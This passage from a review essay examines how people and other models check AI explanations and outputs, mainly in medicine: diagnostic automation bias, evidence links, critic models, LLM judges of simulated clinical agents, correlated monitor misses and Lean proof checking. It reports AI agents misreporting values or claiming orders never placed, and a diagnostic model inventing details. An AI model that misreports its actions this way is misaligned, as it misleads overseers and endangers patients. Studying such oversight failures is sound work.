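| Suggestion wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

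When physicians could see the AI's suggestion, they agreed with it about 18 points more often if it was right and 16 points more often if it was wrong. They seem to have moved toward the AI's answer without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The sample is small, though, and the researchers' adjusted estimate of the increase for wrong suggestions is 17.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8.

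The first column also helps in interpreting other studies, because it shows that physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 40% of the relevant consultations without seeing its advice. One reason is that the AI's only input was the conversation, so a physician who pursued a wrong idea could lead the AI to the same mistake. But some cases can also mislead doctors and models in the same way. Some of the radiologists who "followed" GPT-4's wrong answers would presumably have made the same errors alone, so those percentages overstate how many errors the advice caused.

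The system appeared to help most with the hardest cases, raising accuracy by 43.9 points in the most difficult quarter and lowering it by 7.7 points in the easiest. But Cusacovich and colleagues defined difficulty by how well physicians did without the system, and each case had an average of only three unassisted consultations. A case that three physicians happened to get wrong would count as hard and probably show an improvement whatever help the next physicians had, while a case that all three got right could only stay the same or get worse. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory.

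No group saw the advice only at the end of the consultation, so the experiment can't show whether continuous advice is better or worse than later advice. It also doesn't show which part of the display helped. A suggested question might improve a diagnosis by uncovering a new symptom, even if the physician ignored the list of diseases.

### Which features researchers have isolated

The table shows what each experiment varied and what else changed at the same time.

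| Feature | Experiment | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning | Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4's accuracy and the length of its output |
| Visible reasoning | Xu and colleagues | Nothing about the diagnosis |
| Visible reasoning | Yu and colleagues | Physicians had another chance to reconsider |
| Number of alternatives | Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4's accuracy, output length and depth of reasoning |
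| Order | Xu and colleagues | Whether the advice was visible at the final decision |
| Length | None | – |

Visible reasoning is the feature researchers have isolated best. In Xu's experiment, which kept the underlying answer the same, written reasons made laypeople's errors worse and had no clear effect on physicians' accuracy. In Kayser and colleagues' X-ray experiment, which also held the advice constant, doctors and medical students did worse with written reasons than with heat maps when the advice was wrong. But Xu's explanations were only a few bullet points and Kayser's about a sentence long, so the chain-of-thought format that did best with radiologists hasn't been tested this way.

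The effect of the number of alternatives is unknown. The ranked list's poor result is a good reason to be wary of that format, but it doesn't show that a list of two would be safer than a list of five, or that a list with fuller reasoning would fail too. Researchers have not isolated the effect of length either. Rezaeian and colleagues found that elaborate explanations slowed clinicians down, but the explanations they compared differed in content as well as length.

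A trial could separate the effects of these features by choosing the AI's diagnosis for each case in advance, including some wrong ones, and using the same diagnosis in every format. Specialists would see it with or without step-by-step reasons, with or without alternatives, and before or after giving their own answer. A group without AI would show how often specialists make the same errors unaided. Long and short versions of the reasons would need the same flaw, because leaving the faulty step out of the short version would change the explanation's content as well as its length.

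## Designs that make checking cheaper or harder to skip

People check an AI's answer more often when checking is quick and they would lose something by getting it wrong. Designers can therefore put evidence next to each claim, mark doubtful statements, or require reviewers to complete a step before moving on. The clearest gains in error detection were among crowdworkers and students. Comparison images did not help physicians when the AI was wrong, and doctors who edited an AI's case notes made the diagnoses worse more often than better.

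### When a check is worth making

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who accept wrong advice are often making a trade-off. They weigh, mostly without deliberating, what a check would cost against what it would gain. In symbols, a reviewer who thinks this way checks an answer when

q × L > C

Here q is the reviewer's estimate of the chance of an error, L is the loss a check would avoid, and C is the verification cost.

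Suppose an AI drafts a message telling a patient that their last kidney test was normal. Finding the result in the record takes the doctor 90 seconds. The doctor believes that one such statement in 100 is wrong and that fixing a mistake would take an hour. By that estimate, checking saves an average of 0.01 × 3,600 = 36 seconds, less than the 90 it takes, so the doctor skips it. If the draft links to the test result and checking takes 10 seconds, the doctor will check.

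This choice can go wrong in several ways. If 5% of such statements are actually wrong, the check is worth 180 seconds, and the doctor should have checked even without the link. The hour counts only the doctor's own loss, but most of the harm from a missed kidney problem falls on the patient. Checks can also miss errors, and a reviewer who would notice only half of them gains half as much from checking.

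*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, which an account of the model's reasoning doesn't necessarily do. Fok and Weld add that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation, which limits what any design can achieve. They also distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and by its strategy. A doctor who skips a long check on a very small risk may have followed a sensible strategy even if the AI's statement turns out to be wrong.

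### Mazes with visible mistakes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the trade-off in five experiments with 731 people from an online panel. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

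On small mazes, seeing the drawn route didn't change how often people accepted wrong suggestions, probably because solving the maze was about as easy as checking the route. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could see the route. A written version of the route ("left, up, right") was no better than the bare answer, presumably because following it took so much work. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent.

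In the most extreme version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this accepted none of the wrong suggestions. But a real system can color its mistakes this way only if something has already found them.

A large maze suits explanations unusually well because it is hard to solve but easy to check, whereas a diagnosis can be hard to check even when the reasons are given. The effect of the bonus may not carry over to clinicians either, since the junior clinicians who read GPT-4o's medical information detected no more hallucinations when the clinical stakes were higher. They may have checked more carefully without finding more, or they may not have known which statements were dangerous until they noticed the errors.

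### Links from each claim to its evidence

Linking a sentence in a machine-written note to its source in the transcript makes checking less work because the reviewer doesn't have to search. In Asgari and colleagues' study of such notes, the average transcript had 110 sentences, so a reviewer reading from the top would get through about 55 before finding the source of one sentence. With a link, the reviewer would read one short passage and judge whether it supported the sentence.

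Links help much less with omissions, which far outnumbered hallucinations in those notes, because a missing fact has no link to check. A link can also lead to a real passage that supports only part of the claim, so the reviewer still has to read it critically.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested a related idea on school math problems. They randomly assigned undergraduates to one of four formats and analyzed the results of 125. One format was plain step-by-step text. The other three put the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution and gave each quantity the same color wherever it appeared, so students could quickly see whether a number in the solution matched the one in the problem. Of these three, one showed the solution as text that appeared one step at a time, one as lines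 resembling computer code, and one as a graph with arrows between the steps.

Each student judged ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error, and tried to identify the faulty step.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Colored text, step by step | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
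| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students were significantly more accurate with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text, both at judging whether a solution was correct and at finding the wrong step. The first result is weak evidence on its own. Each student saw only one correct solution, so calling every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average for any format. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. The improvement in finding the wrong step is more convincing, because greater suspicion alone would not have helped students find it.

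Time did not differ significantly between any two formats, so the tools seem to have improved detection without slowing students down. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is very unlikely to be right for all three, but the comparisons between individual formats don't have this problem.

Students' opinions only partly matched their performance. They rated the graph highest for helping them spot errors, and they spotted the most with it. But they rated both the colored text and the plain text low for this, even though the colored text raised the share of faulty steps they identified by 13 percentage points.

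The experiment tested the colors, the side panel and the new layouts together, so it can't show which feature helped. The students checked short arguments of four to seven steps, with everything they needed on the screen. In a patient's record, by contrast, the relevant fact may be in a scanned letter from another hospital, and two documents may disagree.

### Comparable images in radiology

A radiologist can also check an AI's diagnosis by comparing the scan with confirmed examples of the same condition. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, built a display for this. When the AI suggests a collapsed lung, for example, the doctor sees four chest X-rays that other physicians have confirmed show collapsed lungs and decides whether the new one looks like them.

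The experiment included 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three in each of four conditions, by choosing from 14 options. The researchers selected the images so that the AI was right about two-thirds of them. The last column below weights the published figures accordingly.

| Help shown | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Accuracy, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
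| None | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI's answer | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Answer and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Answer and comparable images | 69% | 27% | 55% |

Solomon and colleagues report that comparable images gave the highest overall accuracy, 70%, but that figure matches the accuracy on cases the AI got right. On those cases, physicians with comparable images were about five points more accurate than those with the answer alone. Each figure had a standard error of about six points, so the difference could easily be chance. When the AI was wrong, physicians with comparable images were no more accurate than those with the answer alone.

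The results don't establish the researchers' inference that physicians relied on their own expertise when the AI was wrong. Physicians without AI got only 24% of those X-rays right, so wrong advice could have misled physicians without lowering their accuracy much, as in the skin disease experiment.

The display may also have a weakness as a test of the AI's answer, because all four images show the condition the AI suggested and none shows the main alternative. If two conditions look alike, a scan of one will resemble confirmed examples of the other. Showing examples of both might make the difference easier to see, but this experiment did not include that design.

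The best result for comparable images was among physicians who had little confidence in their diagnosis. They were right about 30% of the time with the images, compared with about 15% with the AI's answer and 10% with a heat map. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the help, which could have changed which cases they felt unsure about, so these groups are not a fair comparison. The groups must also be small. The researchers don't report how long physicians took, so it is unknown how much time comparing four extra images adds.

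### Marking doubtful statements

A designer can point reviewers to the statements that most need checking, instead of making every check easier. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool for reading the long reasoning that some models write before they answer. It shows each step as a circle on a line, colors suspected errors red and draws arcs to later steps that depend on them. Gray marks show where the model expressed uncertainty. Clicking on a suspected error brings up evidence from a web search or the earlier steps it should follow from.

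One participant, a doctoral student in machine learning, used the tool on a question about a baseball player's 1977 season. The model first hedged some statistics with phrases such as "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the numbers as fact, although the model had found no new evidence for them. A reader who started near the end would have seen no sign of doubt. The links between steps let the student trace the confident statement back to the original guess.

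ReasonDiag often flags sentences that contain no error. Chen and colleagues had annotators label the errors in 13 pieces of reasoning. The tool flagged 80% of the erroneous sentences on average, but only 31% of its flags marked real errors. At those rates, it would flag about 26 sentences in a 100-sentence explanation with ten errors, and eight of those flags would be right. The 74 unflagged sentences would still contain two errors.

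A reader who checked only the flagged steps would save about three-quarters of the work and miss at least a fifth of the errors. The inequality shows why readers might do this. The chance that a step is wrong is 10% before the tool runs and 2.7% if the tool leaves the step unflagged. If a missed error wastes ten minutes and a check takes 30 seconds, checking a step prevents an average loss of 60 seconds without the tool, but only 16 seconds if the step is unflagged. A reader who knew the tool's error rate could therefore reasonably skip unflagged steps, but one who thought it caught everything would skip them even when the stakes were much higher.

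A misplaced mark can do more harm than no mark, as it did in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues when the system warned about the wrong drug. Marks can still be worth having if they are usually right, since correct alerts prevented most errors in that experiment. A trial of highlighting should report detection rates separately for marked and unmarked errors, because the average rate can rise while unmarked errors become harder to catch.

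False flags are also a problem, because someone who finds that two out of three flags are mistaken may stop looking at them. ReasonDiag makes false flags somewhat easier to deal with by showing how flags are connected. About 44% of its false flags arose because the tool had misjudged an earlier step, so a reader who cleared that step could dismiss several later flags at once.

### Clearer reasoning without better verdicts

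Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag with 16 people from a university, in fields from finance to ocean engineering. Participants rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.0 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. Some found the many crossing lines hard to follow, and one said that working out why a step was wrong still took a fair amount of thought. The researchers did not measure how many errors participants found or compare them with people reading plain text, so the favorable ratings don't establish that the tool helped people detect more errors.

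*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) did compare its tool with plain text. The tool, ReTrace, divides a model's reasoning into phases such as defining the problem, trying a solution and verifying it. Users see a summary of each phase and can open it to read the original text. One version arranges the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and the other puts them on a timeline. Eighteen people from a university, 11 of them in computer science or engineering, used both versions and plain text on three problems.

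| | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on the model's answer | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Summary of the model's strategy, median out of 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Perceived workload, median (lower is easier) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

Participants understood the model's strategy better with ReTrace, and all but one preferred it to plain text. They also reported a significantly lower workload with the blocks. Neither version improved their verdicts on the answer or significantly changed how long they took. The problems were too easy to show much difference in verdicts. One, for example, only asked for the sum of 48 and half of 48. ReTrace could help with harder problems, but this experiment gives no evidence of that.

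Neither tool has been tested with specialists checking work in their own profession. In the closest case, a mathematics undergraduate used ReasonDiag to check a model's 97-step reasoning on a subtraction problem. She traced the wrong answer to a digit that the model had failed to reduce after borrowing from it. A doctor could trace a conclusion back to a premise in the same way, but would then need to know whether the premise was true of the patient.

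### Steps that reviewers have to complete

Cognitive forcing makes checking harder to skip, for example by making reviewers wait for the AI's explanation or give their own answer first. In terms of the inequality, a compulsory wait reduces the time saved by not checking. If the doctor with the kidney result has to spend 60 seconds on the page anyway, a 90-second check adds only 30 seconds, which is less than the 36 seconds the check is worth.

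The best-known experiment is by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, it found that cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow the AI's predictions, whether they were wrong or right. This could mean that forcing made people more willing to reject advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Participants also performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that asked its doctors which version they preferred might reject the one that worked best.

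More recent experiments with physicians don't settle whether it helps to make specialists answer on their own before consulting the AI. In the skin disease experiment, diagnosing alone first made no significant difference to final accuracy. In Yu and colleagues' 2025 study of rare blood diseases, every physician had to answer first, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse without that step.

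Reviewers can also complete a forced step without thinking. A doctor can type the first plausible diagnosis to unlock the advice, or answer a message during a compulsory wait. Even reviewers who open the right evidence can still miss the error. Some of Lyell's students looked up the dangerous drug and prescribed it anyway. A log of completed steps is poor evidence that the steps worked. Requiring a specific finding, such as the patient's latest kidney result, would be harder to fake than a wait or a tick box, but it would take longer and would cover only errors the designer had anticipated.

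### Doctors who approve an AI's consultation

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a system that makes a doctor's approval a required step. It interviews a patient by text without giving a diagnosis or personal advice. It then writes a case note, with its proposed diagnoses and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor reviews these later and either sends the message, with or without edits, or asks for a follow-up consultation.

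The doctor works on a screen with the interview transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. Ten physicians helped design it, and all of them wanted the transcript within reach. The transcript lets doctors catch errors that look reasonable in the note alone. In one case, g-AMIE left a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of the note, then cited the supposed absence of that pain as a reason an inflamed gallbladder was less likely.

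The researchers tested the system on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. For comparison, early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same restrictions. Twenty experienced doctors reviewed the results without knowing who had conducted each interview, and independent physicians rated the notes before and after editing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

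Reviewing a g-AMIE case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study, so the comparison is not between randomly assigned groups. Doctors took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the human interviewers' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. They still preferred overseeing g-AMIE. In later interviews, seven of them described editing as mentally demanding.

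The doctors sent g-AMIE's message, often after changes, in 93.3% of the scenarios. They saw a clinically important reason to edit the plan in half of the cases, more often than for any other part. Common changes were adding tests, referring patients for more urgent care and removing invented details. Doctors also shortened the notes, often by deleting g-AMIE's reasons for its list of diagnoses. The researchers report that the doctors consistently corrected invented details, but this finding comes from a qualitative review, not a count of errors caught and missed.

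The edits did not reliably improve the cases. According to the independent physicians, editing improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about four of the 60 scenarios, made them worse in 13 and made no difference in the rest. They also thought the doctors had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of the scenarios. In the early-career doctors' cases, editing improved the diagnoses in about 12 scenarios.

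Vedadi and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may explain part of this pattern, since diagnoses that start out good have more room to get worse. The independent physicians may also have disagreed with the reviewers about what makes a good note, because the study did not specify a clinic or the tests it could offer. But if the reviewers had been finding many serious errors, there would probably have been more than four improvements. The reviewers had no special training in the task, and practice might help.

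The division of work also limited what the reviewing doctors could find out. In its interviews, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenario writers considered important, more than either human group. A reviewing doctor could see from the transcript that g-AMIE had not asked about chest pain, for example, but could not ask the patient. The doctors could only send the message or request another consultation, and several wanted something in between, such as a quick call.

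## Using other machines to check the explanation

A second AI model can read an explanation first and list possible errors, so that the specialist judges a short list instead of the whole text. In experiments at OpenAI, reviewers with such lists found many flaws that unaided reviewers missed, although the lists also included problems that did not exist. This works best when the second model catches errors that the first one misses, but two language models often miss the same errors.

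### From an explanation to a short list

Suppose an AI recommends a drug dose for a patient with kidney disease and gives its reasons in 40 sentences. A second model, the critic, checks the recommendation against the patient's record and writes comments on individual sentences. One comment might be that the dose relies on a kidney test from March, although the record contains a worse result from June. The doctor opens both results and decides whether the critic is right and whether the dose should change.

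This reduces the work of checking, because confirming a specific error is usually easier than finding it. But as with ReasonDiag's flags, the doctor still has to check each comment against the record and can't assume that the sentences without comments are correct.

Specialists may also find it hard to check only part of an AI's work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), domain experts overseeing an AI that graded tests tended to start grading the tests themselves. They concluded that this was unachievable and that it was more realistic to check a subset, such as tests with zero or full points, where they expected the AI to do worse.

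### Critics of summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked paid reviewers to list the flaws in short summaries of long passages. Reviewers who also saw eight criticisms written by a model found about 50% more flaws than reviewers without help and took only slightly longer. Many of the extra flaws were minor, and the largest increase was in reports of missing content.

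Some of the summaries contained a planted error that their writers had tried to make hard to detect. Reviewers found the error 45% of the time with the model's criticisms and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the aided reviewers' criticisms valid and 73% of the unaided reviewers', so the help did not noticeably increase false criticisms.

Invented problems were more troublesome in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT on programs in which contractors had planted subtle bugs. It caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also raised many more false or trivial objections than the contractors did. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also reported more that didn't exist.

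Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. They often deleted comments but added them less often, so they mainly removed false alarms and still missed most of the bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. In 24% of the cases where the critic reported a problem, a reviewer who saw its comment agreed that the problem was substantial. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates the critic's effect on reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. A plausible comment may also have persuaded some reviewers that a sound answer was flawed.

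### Evidence or a verdict

A checker may help reviewers more if it shows them only its evidence and not its opinion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 AI-written sentences and non-specialist reviewers from an online panel. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while a majority vote of the reviewers was correct on 80.6%.

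But on the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the people were right 71.3% of the time. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found. Showing them its reasoning, verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. As the people gained practice, showing them evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that included the AI's opinion began to do harm.

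Other attempts to help human judges have been less successful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which AI assistance gave no overall advantage over simply consulting the model. The judges were unlikely to have any relevant information that the model lacked.

A shared critique can also make reviewers' ratings more alike. In a test reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average hardly changed, but an editor would no longer have seen the disagreement, which was a reason to look more closely at the paper. Four ratings are far too few to establish an effect, though.

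In medicine, some tests have compared automated checkers with people but have not measured whether people catch more errors when they use a checker. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for AI-drafted replies to patients. Its concordance with human reviewers on 100 messages was 50%, which was higher than a baseline version's but far too low for it to replace them. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five model judges with clinicians, in which even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. It recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion, since a model can judge one quality well and another poorly.

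### Model judges of clinical actions

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, November 2026) shows which errors a checker is likely to miss. The study took 193 correct runs by AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated patient record system, and made 416 copies, each with one planted error. Six language models with downloadable weights then judged every run. The table shows their detection rates when they could see the agent's actions, the record system's responses and the agent's reasoning. The last column is for a conventional program that applied fixed rules.

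| Planted error | Average judge | Majority of judges | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose wrong by a factor of ten | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Required lab check skipped | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Order reported but never placed | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Lab result ignored | 78% | 85% | 100% |
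| Value misreported | 49% | 35% | 70% |

The judges flagged only about 6% of correct runs overall, but they were worse at telling faulty runs from correct ones when the error was a missing step. For each type of error, Ghafouri took the percentage of faulty runs that the judges flagged and subtracted the percentage of matching correct runs that they flagged. The difference was at least 83 percentage points for errors in patients, doses, units and codes, but at most 74 for missing steps. The judges flagged 95% of the runs with a skipped lab check, so they must also have flagged at least 21% of the matching correct runs. Their suspicion of these runs was therefore partly unrelated to the missing check.

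Misreported values were hardest to catch, even though the judges received material containing the right value. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts on runs with this kind of error. In nine, the judge's explanation included the contradiction between the value and the record. A doctor who saw only the verdict would miss that warning. Majority voting made detection of these errors worse because it discards an error that only two or three of the six judges notice.

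The judges did better when they could see what the record system had returned, because without it they had nothing to check reported values against. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered detection of misreported values by 18 percentage points. Apparently, a rationale can make it harder for models, as well as people, to reject a wrong answer.

No clinicians took part, so the study doesn't show how many errors a doctor would catch with a judge's help. The tasks were short, and each run had at most one planted error. Stronger models might do better. Even a good judge would produce many false alarms where errors are rare. If one run in 100 were faulty, only about a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be right.

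### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose a doctor and a critic each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 40% get through and the critic adds nothing. For miss rates m₁ and m₂,

share missed by both = m₁ × m₂ + r × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

Here r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they coincide. With r = 0.5, 28% of errors go undetected.

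Checkers that never communicate can still have correlated misses, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all errors are hard, and two checkers each miss 10% of the easy errors and 70% of the hard ones. Each checker misses 40% overall. Together they miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% of all errors, compared with 16% if their misses were independent.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) applies this idea to hospitals. It cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. It also cites research on mammograms in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI. But a study of 2,133 vignettes by Zöller and colleagues found that models' errors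 differed more from physicians' errors than from other models' errors. A doctor may therefore complement a model better than a second model would.

Ghafouri's results fit this. Combining six language models widened the gap between the share of faulty runs flagged and the share of correct runs flagged only from 81 to 85 points, because the models' errors largely overlapped. Combining their majority vote with the rule-based checker raised the detection rate from 87% to 97%. The rules caught all the ignored lab results but missed every wrong code, while the language models caught nearly all the wrong codes. The comparison somewhat favors the rules, because Ghafouri kept only correct runs that the rule-based checker had passed, so the study can't show how often the rules raise false alarms.

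Amoei and colleagues propose that, before adopting a model, hospitals have clinicians and the model judge the same cases separately and measure how often both are wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, roughly half as many.

The model in this example could still be useful, since it is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong. It is harder to know which of them to believe when they disagree. The clinician is wrong in 57% of the 140 cases where exactly one of them is wrong, so always deferring to either would lose many correct answers. Amoei and colleagues would send disagreements to a second clinician who works independently.

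Their proposed audit would be difficult to carry out. They suggest, for example, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a pair of models with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Each case also needs an agreed right answer.

A checker can lose its independence once it sees the first answer. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues. The model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3% when it answered first. A critic has to read the answer it criticizes, but it could first reach its own conclusion from the record alone, which would provide a further check on the answer.

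### Reasoning that a weaker model can follow

If a hospital used a small, cheap model to check a stronger one, the small model might not be able to follow the stronger one's reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on mathematics, graduate-level science and law school logic questions. They showed weaker models more and more of each piece, starting from the beginning, and measured how often those models could then reach the right answer.

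The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped. Across all 12, the more accurate models tended to produce somewhat less helpful reasoning (correlation −0.39). But a model can do well on both, as Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for helpfulness and third for accuracy. Short reasoning was often less helpful, perhaps because it left out steps that a strong model doesn't need.

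In mathematics, reasoning that was easier to continue was also easier to check. When weak models flagged such reasoning as wrong, they were more often right. In science, this relationship disappeared after the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that a weak model can redo a calculation but can't work out a scientific fact it doesn't know. Much of medicine is more like the science questions, so clearer steps may not be enough for a weak checker there. The researchers did not test human readers, who might have different difficulties.

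### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the strongest checkers. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing mathematically precise definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, however long, nobody has to read the steps to know that the formal statement is true.

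Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 mathematics problems on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that about 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but these three did not. Readers can easily miss a sign error in a long argument, but a complete Lean proof containing one would normally fail to compile.

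People must still confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Xena gives a two-line Lean version that uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. For instance, if a formal theorem covered only even numbers, a valid proof would establish nothing about odd ones.

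For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary of the paper's result. A reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think the computer had checked the whole claim.

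Confirming the statement can be a large job. Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The definitions are still far shorter than the proof, and they need checking only once before other work can use them.

The kernel can have bugs too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now includes four additional kernels, so users can recheck a proof with several programs. One, con-leche, comes with a proof that its checking method is consistent, but a bug in the software that runs it could still cause a mistake. Another, con-ron, uses the same method in a different programming language, so the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both.

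### Why most clinical claims can't be checked this way

A Lean proof starts from exact definitions and accepted rules, and its conclusion follows with certainty. A diagnosis such as "this patient's breathlessness is probably due to heart failure" has neither property, because it depends on how much weight to give a faint sound in the chest, how common the disease is in similar patients, and what nobody has yet asked or tested. Two competent doctors can agree on every recorded fact and still disagree about the diagnosis. A computer could check a calculation of the probability, but someone would still have to choose its inputs.

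A program can check some parts of a clinical explanation much as it can check mathematics. It can confirm that a dose matches the patient's weight, that a quoted potassium level matches the record, or that a required test came before an order. Ghafouri's rule-based checker caught all 38 skipped lab checks this way. But it had no rule that caught a wrong drug code, and it would have accepted a potassium level that a laboratory had entered for the wrong patient.

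## Checking in everyday work: rare errors, limited time and legal responsibility

Experts who catch an error in an experiment may miss the same error at work, where errors are rarer, reviews continue all day and nobody announces a test. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes research by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which mammogram readers missed 12% of a set of cancers when cancers were common among the images, and 30% of the same cancers in the clinic. No study appears to have made this comparison for AI explanations, so the detection rates in earlier sections may be too high for everyday practice.

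### Rare targets

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Targets can be even rarer in real searches. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North American breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

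Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, give three possible reasons why people miss more targets when targets are rare: they may stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before calling something a target, or be less likely to look at items that resemble one.

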